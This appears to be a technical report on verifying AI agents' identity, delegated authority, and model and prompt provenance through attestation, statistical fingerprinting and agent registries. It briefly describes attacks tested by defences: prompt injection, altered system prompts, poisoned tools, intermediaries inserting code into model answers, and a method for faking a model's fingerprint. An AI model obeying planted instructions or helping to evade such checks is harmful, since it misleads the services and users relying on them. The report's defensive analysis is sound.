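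GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent should be able to pass on its mandate. The company could instead issue a separate mandate to every agent, which would keep the officer in control. But some agents exist only for one small task, so the company would have to issue new mandates constantly.

Even a payment by a single agent can involve five parties with separate obligations. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, who worked on the delegation token with South, lists the customer, the AI company, the cloud company that runs the agent, the startup that connects it to the payment system, and the bank. None of these designs yet solves the problem that Otsuka and colleagues found in tracing authority along a chain of agents. Until one does, a service that handles large sums would be wise to accept only short chains or to ask the customer directly.

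### The privacy objection

User identifiers carry the same risk of cross-site tracking as the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed. An OpenID provider could track a user without the sites' help, because services may contact it whenever they check a token. South and colleagues acknowledge that its logs could connect a person's activity across many sites.

Strict identification would also exclude some people. Someone without a government ID who doesn't want to enrol with World ID could find agents of little use for banking. Many people are already reluctant. In a survey by the identity company Signicat, cited by Biometric Update, only 15% of 4,050 consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity, while 95% of financial providers planned to support applications started by authorised agents.

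An optional scheme can become compulsory in practice. Cloudflare presents its readable names for agents as optional, but according to Search Engine Journal it also says that merchants can "enforce identification requirements". Cloudflare compares unidentified agents to people who use a VPN, which hides a user's internet address. It says they aren't necessarily untrustworthy, but they "need to prove themselves more". If most large shops required identification, people who refused to identify themselves would be largely unable to shop through an agent.

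**Per-site identifiers** make it harder to track a customer across sites. Cloudflare's hashed user ID is different at every site, so two shops can't match their customers by comparing IDs. This protects someone who reads the news more than someone who buys a camera, because both shops may have the buyer's name and address anyway. Cloudflare generates the IDs for both shops, so the customer has to trust Cloudflare not to link them. The framework's unique level deliberately gives up this protection by using the same identifier everywhere.

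With **selective disclosure**, the user holds a signed credential and shows each service only the parts it needs. A wine merchant's software could check that the customer is over 18 and has allowed the agent to spend $60, without receiving a name or date of birth. South and colleagues add that such credentials can work without a central provider that sees every check. They expect most organisations to combine these credentials with existing login systems, because developers would otherwise have to rebuild functions those systems already have, such as renewing and revoking tokens. Even when the name is hidden, a credential that shows the same signature at every site can be used to track the user. The issuer can avoid this by supplying a batch of single-use copies, each with a different signature.

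**Identifying users only for consequential actions** would leave most agent visits anonymous, because most visits involve only reading or comparing. A shop could let agents browse freely and require an account code only when they pay. Help Net Security reports that Arkose Labs is planning a similar feature, which will let businesses mark steps such as moving money as sensitive and require a person to confirm them before the agent continues. Websites can also deal with some nuisances without identifying anyone. Cloudflare's proposals include small payments for access and MOLE, a protocol that limits how many requests an agent makes without needing a code for each user.

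This last reply seems the most persuasive for a retrofit, partly because it also means fewer services and users have to change anything. Its weakness is that the website decides which actions are consequential. A bank has an obvious reason to identify whoever is moving money, but a shop that wants data for advertising could also demand identification from an agent that is only checking a price.

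## Proving which model and code an agent runs

An agent's credentials can stay valid when its software changes. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant asks a hospital for a patient's treatment records. It presents the insurer's certificate and the patient's permission, which the hospital verifies. But the night before, an engineer at the insurer replaced the assistant's language model with a cheaper one that nobody had tested on medical records. The hospital can't tell, because the assistant still has the same key, certificate and permission.

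The insurer could add a signed statement of the model's name to each request. But *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that such a signature proves only that the software held the right key, not which software it was. The insurer's SPIRE system may check the exact program image before issuing a certificate, but then the hospital has to trust that system. Proof that doesn't depend on the insurer has to come from hardware that the insurer can't rewrite.

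### How remote attestation works

Many recent server processors can set aside a *trusted execution environment*, a region of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprints, and cloud companies rent it out as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The same hardware supports *remote attestation*, in which a machine proves to an outsider what software it has loaded. If the claims assistant and its model both run on the insurer's rented server, the procedure is roughly this:

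1. The insurer builds a release of the assistant and publishes its approved value, a hash of the software.
2. When the server starts the protected region, the hardware hashes the software that starts there. That software adds the hashes of whatever it loads next, such as the model's weights. The combined result is the *measurement*.
3. The hospital sends the assistant a random number.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the assistant's public key. It uses a key built into the chip, which the chip's manufacturer has certified.
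5. The hospital checks the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with the approved value.
6. From then on, it accepts only requests signed with the key in the report. Otherwise the insurer could obtain a good report from one machine and send requests from another.

The check is quick enough to run at the start of a connection. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that checking a server's processor and graphics chip together took about 1.18 seconds on pre-production hardware.

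*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that how much the report proves depends on the chip's security, trust in its manufacturer and up-to-date approved values. It also depends on who approved the value. If the insurer alone supplies it, a match shows that the insurer runs what it declared. The hospital learns more if an independent auditor has examined that release and signed its hash.

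### What the hospital can check about one agent

The measurement covers only what is on the protected server, and an agent usually depends on a good deal more.

| Part of the claims assistant | What the hardware can measure | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container (the packaged program and its libraries) | A hash of the image | Whether the program has faults |
| Model on the same server | A hash of the weights | What the model will do with a particular claim |
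| Model run by another company | The address and model name in the assistant's settings | Which weights produced the answer |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | A hash of the text, if the program reports it | Whether the instructions are sensible |
| Tools on the same server | A hash of their code | Whether the data they return is correct |
| Tools run by other companies | Their names and published descriptions | Whether the code behind them has changed |
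| Claim files and conversations | Nothing in advance | Whether they contain planted instructions |

The system prompt is easy to miss because programs often read it from a database after they start, so a hash of the container doesn't cover it. The insurer has to change the program to hash each prompt it loads and add the hash to the report.

Such a report has no settled format. *EAT-AI-Agents* (Messous, 2026), an individual's internet draft, defines fields for the model's hash, the origin of its training data and its data policies, but leaves prompts and tools for later. TRACE, another draft, ties the model's identity to a measurement of the running software and a hash of the record of tool calls, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

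### Designs that researchers have built

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks an agent's model, tools and prompt without special hardware. Just before the model runs, a checkpoint of about 350 lines of code compares the model, the search tool's function name and a hash of the system prompt with their approved versions. The test used eight simulated organisations, all inside one running program.

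The developers generally ran each attack 75 times, using five wordings and five models. The check blocked every attempt to replace an agent's model with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without it, every swap succeeded because the older model completed the task. The check also let the system stop all altered prompts, up from 27%, and all poisoned tools, up from 81%.

Across all 14 kinds of attack, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, but part of that rise came from certificates and limits on what agents may do. Adding the checks on model, tools and prompt raised the share from 61% to 76%. Prompt injection still succeeded about half the time. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the system on (92%) as with it off (91%).

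The system's checks took only about 174 microseconds per request in total, partly because they measured so little. The simulation compared values inside a single program and did not measure the program file, the container or the machine. It also tested whether an organisation could check its own agents. A separate software package lets an organisation check a caller's model, tools and prompt too, but it relies on a report from the caller's own machine. The package would catch the careless engineer at the insurer, but an insurer that wanted to deceive the hospital could report the approved model and run another.

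**VET**, proposed in *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), is designed to work even if the host is dishonest. It gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document. Every output comes with a *verifiable execution trace*, a set of proofs that the listed parts produced it.

When another company runs the model, the main proof is a notarised web session, which doesn't require the model provider to change anything. The agent's host and an independent notary set up the encrypted connection to the provider together, so that neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the conversation. Afterwards the notary signs a commitment to the conversation, similar to a hash, and the host reveals the parts it wants to prove while keeping its API key hidden.

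A direct call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. The first notarised call took about 2.5 seconds and the 32nd about 6.6, because each call sends the whole conversation again. Across five models, the first notarised call took 16% to 77% longer than a direct one, and the 32nd took between 1.9 and 7.9 times as long. Sending requests through a relay in protected hardware added at most about 20% to the response time, but the relay handles the conversation unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues therefore used the relay for public market prices and the notary for the model in a test agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent took 5.8 seconds on average to make a decision, which is fast enough for occasional trades.

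These tests measured speed. The claim that a host can't forge a trace rests instead on a mathematical argument that assumes an honest notary and an honest model provider. A notarised session proves that an answer came from Anthropic's address, but it can't show which weights Anthropic used. The host can also replay an old proof, or request several answers and choose which one to show.

A purely mathematical proof of the model's computation would remove the need to trust the provider, but it is far too slow. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof time of about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

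**AgentDID** (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses credentials instead of measurements. It registers each agent's identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An issuer then tests the agent's claims about its model and tools and signs those it accepts. To test the model, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks for a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's output. To test the tools, it asks the agent to use them.

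Before working with this agent, a second agent checks its signed credentials and gives it a small task that requires the declared tools. The second agent can also compare hashes to confirm that both have the same record of their conversation. Registration took 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88. The later check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once.

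The watermark test works only for models whose developers have added a suitable watermark, and Xu and colleagues report no success rate for it. The credential also describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. The small task shows that the agent can still use its tools, but another model might also complete it.

### Testing a model by its answers

The insurer may itself be unsure which model it is getting, especially if it buys access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the makers don't sell them. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve a particular model) from three resellers. Eleven failed a *fingerprint* test, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions,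 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These are risky sellers, so the failure rate is weak evidence about established suppliers.

A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this when the buyer has its own copy of the model, as it can with *open weights*, which anyone may download. The buyer sends about 200 prompts and uses its copy to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token (a word or part of one) is more surprising the less likely the model was to choose it. The score for an answer is:

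z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If an answer's total surprise is 90, the model's expected total is 60 and the standard deviation is 8, then the answer's score, z, is (90 − 60) / 8 = 3.75. The test counts answers with a score above 3. Honest suppliers use different settings, such as a higher *temperature*, which makes a model's word choices more random. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for the shift. If the supplier has substituted another model, a few answers still look odd after this adjustment. The buyer raises the alarm if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

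On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip. But in one setting the test never caught an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests. When a different company served that older version, the test caught it 69% of the time with only 200 requests. A good detection rate for one supplier therefore may not hold for another.

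Only the maker of a closed model such as GPT-5 has its weights, so a buyer must identify the model some other way. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random numbers. Each model's numbers deviate from randomness in their own way, so the buyer can compare a reseller's numbers with those from a trusted source. When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The average excludes pairs of models whose numbers were too similar to tell apart.

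The same test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of suppliers that were serving the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in how the suppliers ran it, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. Such a result is useful to a buyer who needs identical behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a supplier swapped the model.

Suppliers can also cheat on the tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how to train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, a method that got past four tests across three model families. Even when a supplier passes without cheating, the result covers only the period of the test, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out, so the supplier could switch models the next day.

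These tests help the insurer more than the hospital. The insurer can send its supplier 200 prompts, while the hospital sees only requests for records and has no direct access to the model behind them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Companies often train an existing model further on their own data, which changes its weights and therefore its hash. The insurer may want to show that its model descends from one an auditor examined. A close relationship between the two models is evidence of origin, but further training can change behaviour, so the audit's results may no longer apply.

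Researchers who have the weights of two models can compare them directly. According to *Witness Overlap* (2026), most comparisons show that two models are related but not which came first. The paper proposes using a third model from the same family to work out the order.

*Stemma* (2026) needs full access only to the suspected parent and tests the other model through its answers. It assumes the supplier hasn't adapted its model to evade the test. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list of possible relatives instead of a yes or no. The user chooses the confidence level in advance. At 95%, the list should miss a true relative in no more than 5% of cases.

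A developer can also test whether someone trained another model independently of its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests whose false-alarm rate the developer can set exactly. The tests require at least part of the developer's training data in its original order, which many developers won't disclose, and they are expensive to run, so they suit a dispute over copying better than a hospital's daily checks.

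### Why provenance is hard to add late

An operator can sign its agents' requests on its own, but it usually needs other companies' help to prove provenance, because agents often call a model that someone else runs. In that case, attestation of the insurer's server covers only the program that calls the model. Covering the model too would require its provider to run it in protected hardware and pass on the attestation reports, or at least sign the model's answers. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewriting the Response Path* that providers attach nothing to their answers that an agent could use to verify them.

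Intermediaries make this worse because they can read and change what passes through them. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 popular applications they examined let users choose their own intermediary or supply their own key. They also cite a separate study of 428 intermediaries, in which nine inserted code into the model's answers.

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of an answer that the agent will act on, such as a command to edit a file. Before the agent acts, a small program on the user's machine puts these parts into a standard form, because honest intermediaries often reformat them, and then checks the signature. In a test on widely used intermediary software, the method rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The agent needs no change, but the provider has to take part.

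*VeriRouter* (2026) also relies on providers' signatures, which let a customer verify which model answered when an intermediary chooses the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) doesn't need the provider's help because it runs the intermediary in protected hardware. This can show that the intermediary passed the answer on faithfully, but not which model the provider ran.

**Frequent changes** are a burden even when the insurer controls everything. If an employee corrects one comma in the system prompt, its hash changes, and the hospital's check fails unless the insurer published the new approved value before releasing the prompt. The hospital should accept both the old and new values until every copy of the assistant has switched, and then drop the old one. If it keeps accepting the old value, an attacker could go back to an old prompt with a known weakness. In VET, a change to the listed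 model or tools even gives the agent a new identifier.

The insurer can reduce this work by having the measured program accept any prompt the insurer has signed. The measurement then stays the same when the prompt changes. This gives the hospital weaker assurance, because it learns that the insurer approved the prompt but not which prompt the assistant is using.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence list what it depends on, such as the model, a tool, a policy or the hardware. After a change, the operator reuses only the evidence whose dependencies are all unchanged. For example, a new model would invalidate test results for the assistant's answers, but not the proof of who built its container.

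Some changes happen without the insurer's knowledge. A company that runs a tool for other people's agents can pass a check when an agent connects and then alter the tool. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) gives the example of a read-only tool that later gained the ability to change data. The connection check establishes which company runs the server, and separate monitoring has to detect later changes.

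Once people have downloaded an **open-weight model**, its developer can't add a watermark or a key to their copies. The developer can publish signed hashes of the original files so that users can check their own copies, but an agent can't prove to a service which model it runs by presenting a hash, because anyone can copy one. The user would have to run the model in protected hardware, which most people who run agents at home have little reason to rent. Even then, a model that the user has trained further or compressed to fit a smaller machine won't match the published hash.

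### When hardware evidence is worth the effort

Hardware evidence makes most sense when the service has reason to doubt the operator. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes an operator legally required to run a particular audited model on particular hardware. Hardware evidence also suits agents that manage other people's money, since Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In both cases, the agent should change rarely enough for someone to examine each release. If the operator runs the model itself, the extra computing time is modest, up to about 30% according to Grigor and colleagues.

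A signed statement from the model provider is enough if the service trusts the provider but not the operator or an intermediary. For the hospital, the statement would contain the exact model version, the time, and hashes of the prompt and the answer. The insurer would show the hospital the part of the answer that asks for the records, so that the hospital could match it to the request. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for a similar receipt that also includes details from a hardware attestation.

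The hospital would still have to trust the provider. A provider probably has little to gain from lying for one insurer, but it could save money by using a cheaper model for all its customers. The statistical tests can help detect that substitution.

A shop that sells desk lamps needs neither kind of proof. It has to know that someone will pay, and knowing which model the agent runs doesn't help with that.

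The insurer can start by recording the model version, a hash of the prompt and the tool versions with each action, which requires no special hardware or help from its provider. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* suggests labelling each entry as declared, inferred, verified or unresolved. If the hospital later questions a request, the insurer can look up which configuration it believes was running and how strong its evidence is.

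## Moving old registrations and choosing a registry

New keys and signatures don't cancel an agent's older registrations. A *legacy registration* is an entry, account or allowlisting made under older rules and still accepted by services. Suppose a shop starts checking signatures but keeps a 2024 rule that admits any visitor giving ChatGPT's name. An impostor can still get in by giving that name, without forging a signature.

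### What to do with each kind of old entry

A service can carry an old entry over unchanged, ask the operator to prove control of it again, or let it expire. It has to choose among these options separately for each kind of entry, because carrying everything over keeps the weakest proof in use and deleting everything at once cuts off agents that customers rely on.

| Old registration | What it proves today | What to do | What may break |
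|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist rule for a name or address range | A name proves nothing; an address shows which network sent the request | Add a rule for the operator's signature, log which rule admits each request, then remove the old one | Agents that don't sign yet, including other products that relied on the same rule |
| Client software registered with a login system | Someone registered a program, perhaps years ago | Keep entries whose owners confirm them, and let unused ones expire | Users may have to approve the agent again |
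| Developer account | Someone once controlled an email address or paid a bill | Ask the company to prove control of its domain | Keys that belong to the account stop working if it closes |
| Entry in a supplier's directory | Whatever the supplier checked at the time | Edit the entry to point to the new keys | Websites' rules, if the entry's category or identifier changes |

Rules that identify AI bots by name can fail without any attack. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026* (2026), most operators of AI bots include a version number in the name and change it without notice. A rule for "GPTBot/1.4" stops matching OpenAI's crawler when the name changes to "GPTBot/1.5". At least 25 of the AI bots in Cloudflare's directory send no distinctive name, so these rules can't cover them.

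If an operator gives up rented IP addresses but leaves them on its published list, the next tenant inherits the operator's access. Cloudflare may remove a bot from its directory if the bot's list includes addresses it shares with anyone else.

An entry can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Until July 2026, Cloudflare's default settings admitted every verified bot. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains that under the new policy the label only makes a bot eligible, and the site's choice of categories decides whether it gets in. Sites that have joined Cloudflare since 15 September block agents by default on pages with advertisements. An operator could therefore do nothing wrong, keep its entry and still lose access to new sites.

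Site owners face a similar problem with their rules. Cloudflare has kept its old categories working, including "AI Search", but puts new search crawlers under "Search". A rule that admits only "AI Search" will probably keep admitting the old crawlers but exclude the new ones without any error message.

Before 28 August 2026, an operator that moved its address list or switched to signatures had to submit a new directory entry, according to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*. It can now edit its earlier submission. Cloudflare's software then fetches the address list, confirms the reverse DNS or validates the signature. It also checks for duplicates and for names that overlap with another bot's.

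Operators can't yet claim ownership of an entry in the live directory, though Cloudflare plans to allow this. Until then, a company may have trouble changing an entry that a contractor submitted from another account.

### Registering clients under the Model Context Protocol

In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, changed its preferred way of registering software. The *client* is the part of an agent that connects to a tool. When the tool requires a login, a login server shows the user a screen that names the client and asks for approval.

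The login server needs at least the client's name, which it shows to the user, and the client's *redirect address*, where the server sends a code after the user approves. The client exchanges this code for an access token. If an attacker can register the name "Claude Desktop" with their own redirect address, a user may approve the wrong program.

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the current specification, tells clients to try the available methods in this order:

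1. **Advance registration.** The developer or user has already registered the client with this login server and has an ID for it.
2. **Metadata at a web address.** The client's ID is the address of a small file that describes it.
3. **Dynamic registration.** The client sends its details to the login server, which creates an ID immediately.
4. **Manual entry.** The client asks the user to type in the registration details.

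Advance registration works when the two sides know each other, but no developer can register with every login server in advance. Dynamic registration seemed to solve this, and the protocol recommended it in March 2025. The November 2025 version gave priority to metadata hosted at a web address, and the July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration.

The Model Context Protocol project's blog explains that each copy of a client usually gets its own record, so one person who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two. An administrator may see thousands of records for the same program and cannot safely expire them. To tell a client that its ID is no longer valid, the login server would have to send the user's browser to a redirect address it can no longer check, which an attacker could exploit. Anyone on the internet can also add records. GitLab's *Implement Client ID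 Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* calls the growth unsustainable if there are more than a million such registrations, but that number is an assumption.

**A metadata file** removes the need for a stored record. An operator could publish this one at `https://agent.example/client.json`:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Booking Agent",
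  "redirect_uris": ["https://agent.example/callback"]
}
```

The agent gives the file's address as its ID. The login server fetches the file, confirms that the ID inside matches the address exactly, and checks that the requested redirect address is on the list. It then shows the name to the user. The server can keep a temporary copy of the file, but it has no permanent record to clean up.

This proves that whoever controls agent.example published the description. For a hosted agent, the proof is fairly strong because the code goes back to the same domain. It is weaker for a program on a user's computer. The redirect address usually points to that computer, so another program there could present the same ID and collect the code. The project's blog proposes that the developer's server also log the user in and issue a short-lived signed statement for the client. An attacker would then have to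 break into that server or get through its login.

**The move to metadata files** can be gradual, because a login server can accept both methods. The server announces its support for metadata files, and clients that recognise this switch to using their web addresses as IDs. Users normally have to approve the agent again, since their earlier approval and tokens belong to the old ID. The login server can then delete old records that have gone unused for long enough to rule out use by infrequent jobs.

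The change also affects logs. Dynamic registration often gave each copy of a program its own ID, whereas all copies now share one metadata address. This makes it easy for an administrator to allow or block the whole program, but a service that needs to tell copies apart now has to get that information elsewhere, for example from the token.

Login servers still have many dynamic registrations to move. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working tool servers on the public internet. Of these, 3,233 required no login, 2,312 used fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. Of the OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, though some of the advertised registration addresses did not work.

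Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these servers in depth and found that 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic registration. Many of the flaws, including some in other parts of the login, could let an attacker take over accounts. They tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and let outsiders complete a login, so the percentage doesn't apply to tool servers in general.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers may remove dynamic registration in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, or keep it longer. When Agentic Community's *Client ID Metadata Documents* compared the three registration methods, metadata files were still the least widely supported, and the project's own registry didn't accept them. An operator that needs to reach many tools should therefore support all three for now.

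When a tool's owner changes login servers, a client with an ID from advance or dynamic registration has to register again, because the ID belongs to the server that issued it. A metadata address works with the new server immediately. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that ordinary OAuth systems have long had to keep credentials bound to their issuers. This rule stops one server's credentials from working at another, but it makes moving harder.

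### What an entry proves and who controls it

The **Agent Name Service** builds on domain names that operators already own. Each agent has a name such as `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`, a certificate that ties its key to the domain, and an entry in a public log. Another agent can check that the caller holds the key and that the registration is current. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* says that this check establishes identity and leaves permissions to the application. The example name contains a version number, so a service that matches the full name may have to change its rule after an upgrade.

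In June 2026 the Linux Foundation announced it would launch the service as an open standard. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* quotes the foundation's promise to avoid "proprietary registries or centralized control". Anyone can run the published software, but services still have to agree on whose registrations and logs they trust. The specifications are drafts, and the project's home page doesn't list the number of registered agents.

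An **agent card** requires no registry. It is a file that describes an agent, its abilities and its address, and other agents read it to decide whether to send that agent work. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses these cards. A card at a known web address shows that whoever controls the address published the description, but not that the agent can do what the card describes. Operators publish cards on their own sites, so there is no central list to count or audit.

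**ERC-8004** is a registry that runs on blockchains. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026, and other chains followed within days. Each entry is a token in a digital wallet and can point to a file that describes the agent. An entry proves who controls it, and anyone who pays the transaction fee can create one.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 entries on three chains up to 13 May 2026. The registry also lets people rate agents, so the researchers looked for *Sybil* behaviour, in which one party poses as many reviewers.

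| Chain | Entries | No file address | Valid file and a declared service | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total, had both a valid file and a declared service. The number of working agents may be lower, because the researchers counted declared services, some of which may not respond. Entries without a file address rarely became active later. On Ethereum, 92% of the agents that added an address after registering did so within a day.

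*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two ways people inflate the count of registered agents. Some register one agent from each of many wallets, possibly to collect free tokens, while others register dozens from one wallet. A limit on entries per wallet would stop only the second method. But many entries from one wallet can be legitimate. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 entries and passed on 6,909 to separate addresses.

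The ratings are even easier to manipulate than the count. An attacker can submit a rating for less than six cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the other two chains. The registry can return a simple average and accepts almost any number, so one rating can move an agent's score anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with average m, an attacker who wants the average to become t submits

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

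Suppose an agent has nine ratings with an average of 90. To lower the average to 50, an attacker submits a tenth rating of 10 × 50 − 9 × 90 = −310. The specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and assumes services will choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet.

**Cloudflare** checks the entries in its directory and removes some. A bot earns the Verified label if it identifies itself reliably and Cloudflare has not seen it abuse its access. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that the directory also includes bots that behave badly. A website should therefore check for the label, not just an entry. A copy of the directory from January 2026, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *cloudflare-bot-directory* (2026), had more than 500 entries, compared with more than 800 in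 November.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot in 2025, saying it had tried to get around blocks on sites that had opted out of scraping. Such removals may become more gradual. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) describes a planned "trust band" that will summarize a bot's results in Cloudflare's continual checks on its conduct. Site owners will later be able to set the lowest band they accept, but Cloudflare hasn't announced a date.

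| Registry | What an entry proves | Who controls the entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The agent's key belongs to a domain and its registration is current | The domain's owner, with whoever runs the registration service and log | No count on the project's home page |
| Agent cards | Whoever controls a web address published the description | The publisher | No central list |
| ERC-8004 | The holder of a wallet controls the entry | The wallet's holder | 173,473 on three chains in May 2026, about 7% with a valid file and a declared service |
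| Cloudflare's directory | For Verified entries, Cloudflare has checked the identification and has not seen abuse | Cloudflare | More than 800 in November 2026 |

### What makes a registry hard to leave

*Lock-in* is the difficulty of leaving a format, registry or supplier once others depend on it. One cause is a key or name that belongs to the supplier. If a cloud browser company signs an agent's requests with its own key, a customer who changes supplier loses the identity that websites recognised. The readable names that Cloudflare has proposed, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, would create the same problem, because Cloudflare owns the end of the name. The customer can avoid both problems by using its own domain and key from the start.

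**Reputation** is harder to transfer. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on several chains and found no significant correlation, so a good score on one chain is weak evidence of a good score on another. Cloudflare's trust bands will describe how a bot behaves towards Cloudflare's customers, and other networks may have no reason to accept them. An operator can keep signed records of completed work and resolved complaints, but these help only if the new registry accepts them.

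The owner of an ERC-8004 entry can sell it with its old ratings attached, so a buyer with no history can acquire an established agent's record. A service that relies on ratings should check when the entry last changed owners.

Some services check only one format. Cloudflare's dashboard lets site owners copy a bot's detection ID into their security rules. This is convenient, but the ID is useless if the site moves to another network. A rule based on the operator's domain would be easier to rebuild there. When a format changes, services can accept both versions for a fixed period, as websites can with the old and new Signature-Agent headers.

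**Old entries with no end date** keep everyone dependent on whoever maintains them. Cloudflare's old categories still work in site owners' rules, and the company has set no date for removing them. This avoids breaking websites but gives site owners little reason to update their rules. The Model Context Protocol requires at least a year's notice to developers before a feature can be removed. A service can similarly give each entry on its own allowlist an expiry date and renew it only after a new check.

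### Whether network companies become gatekeepers

Lee and Becker put Cloudflare's share of web domains at more than 20% and call the loss of trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth". An honest operator that Cloudflare removed from its directory by mistake would suffer the same loss. In a Hacker News discussion of Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth page, one commenter accused the company of wanting to become "the central chokepoint for agents" and objected that it was automatically enrolling customers in agent blocking.

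Cloudflare replies that website owners make the final decision and can change its default settings. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reported in October 2025 that Cloudflare had also worked with Amazon's AgentCore on an open registry format. Other organisations can publish their own lists in this format, and any web server can read them. Cloudflare also now tells operators why it rejects a submission, and they can correct and resubmit it.

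The open format helps websites that choose their own lists. It does much less for an operator trying to reach a site behind Cloudflare, which still blocks bots without the Verified label by default. Being on a rival's list doesn't change that unless the site's owner adds a rule. The gatekeeper objection therefore applies mainly to Cloudflare's defaults, and the reply to it would be stronger if site owners could simply select another organisation's list in Cloudflare's settings.

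Lee and Becker also concede that their system may not work for people who can't risk being identified, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest anonymous limits on request rates for these cases.

### How internet routing added proof of ownership late

Networks on the internet announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. For decades they had no reliable way to check these announcements, so one network could announce another's addresses, by mistake or to intercept traffic. The *Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record.

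Address holders had to add these records to a system already in use, and many had received their addresses before modern contracts existed. ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, gives these legacy holders basic registration services without a contract or fee, according to its chief executive (Curran, 2025). But to publish RPKI records, they must sign ARIN's agreement and pay like other customers.

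Many holders objected because signing meant giving up their legacy status, and some had legal concerns about the terms. ARIN's condition gave holders a reason to sign, but those who refused went without RPKI. According to the DNS Research Federation, 32% of ARIN's number resources were ineligible for RPKI in 2023 because no agreement covered them. The federation found that this largely explained why the region appeared to lag behind the global average.

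The contract is no longer the main obstacle. ARIN's figures for 30 September 2025 show 1.66 billion allocated IPv4 addresses, of which 1.54 billion were under an agreement. Only 781 million, or 47.1%, had valid RPKI coverage. Of the roughly 880 million without coverage, only about 120 million lacked an agreement. These figures count addresses, while the 2023 figure counts number resources in general, so comparing them doesn't measure how quickly holders signed.

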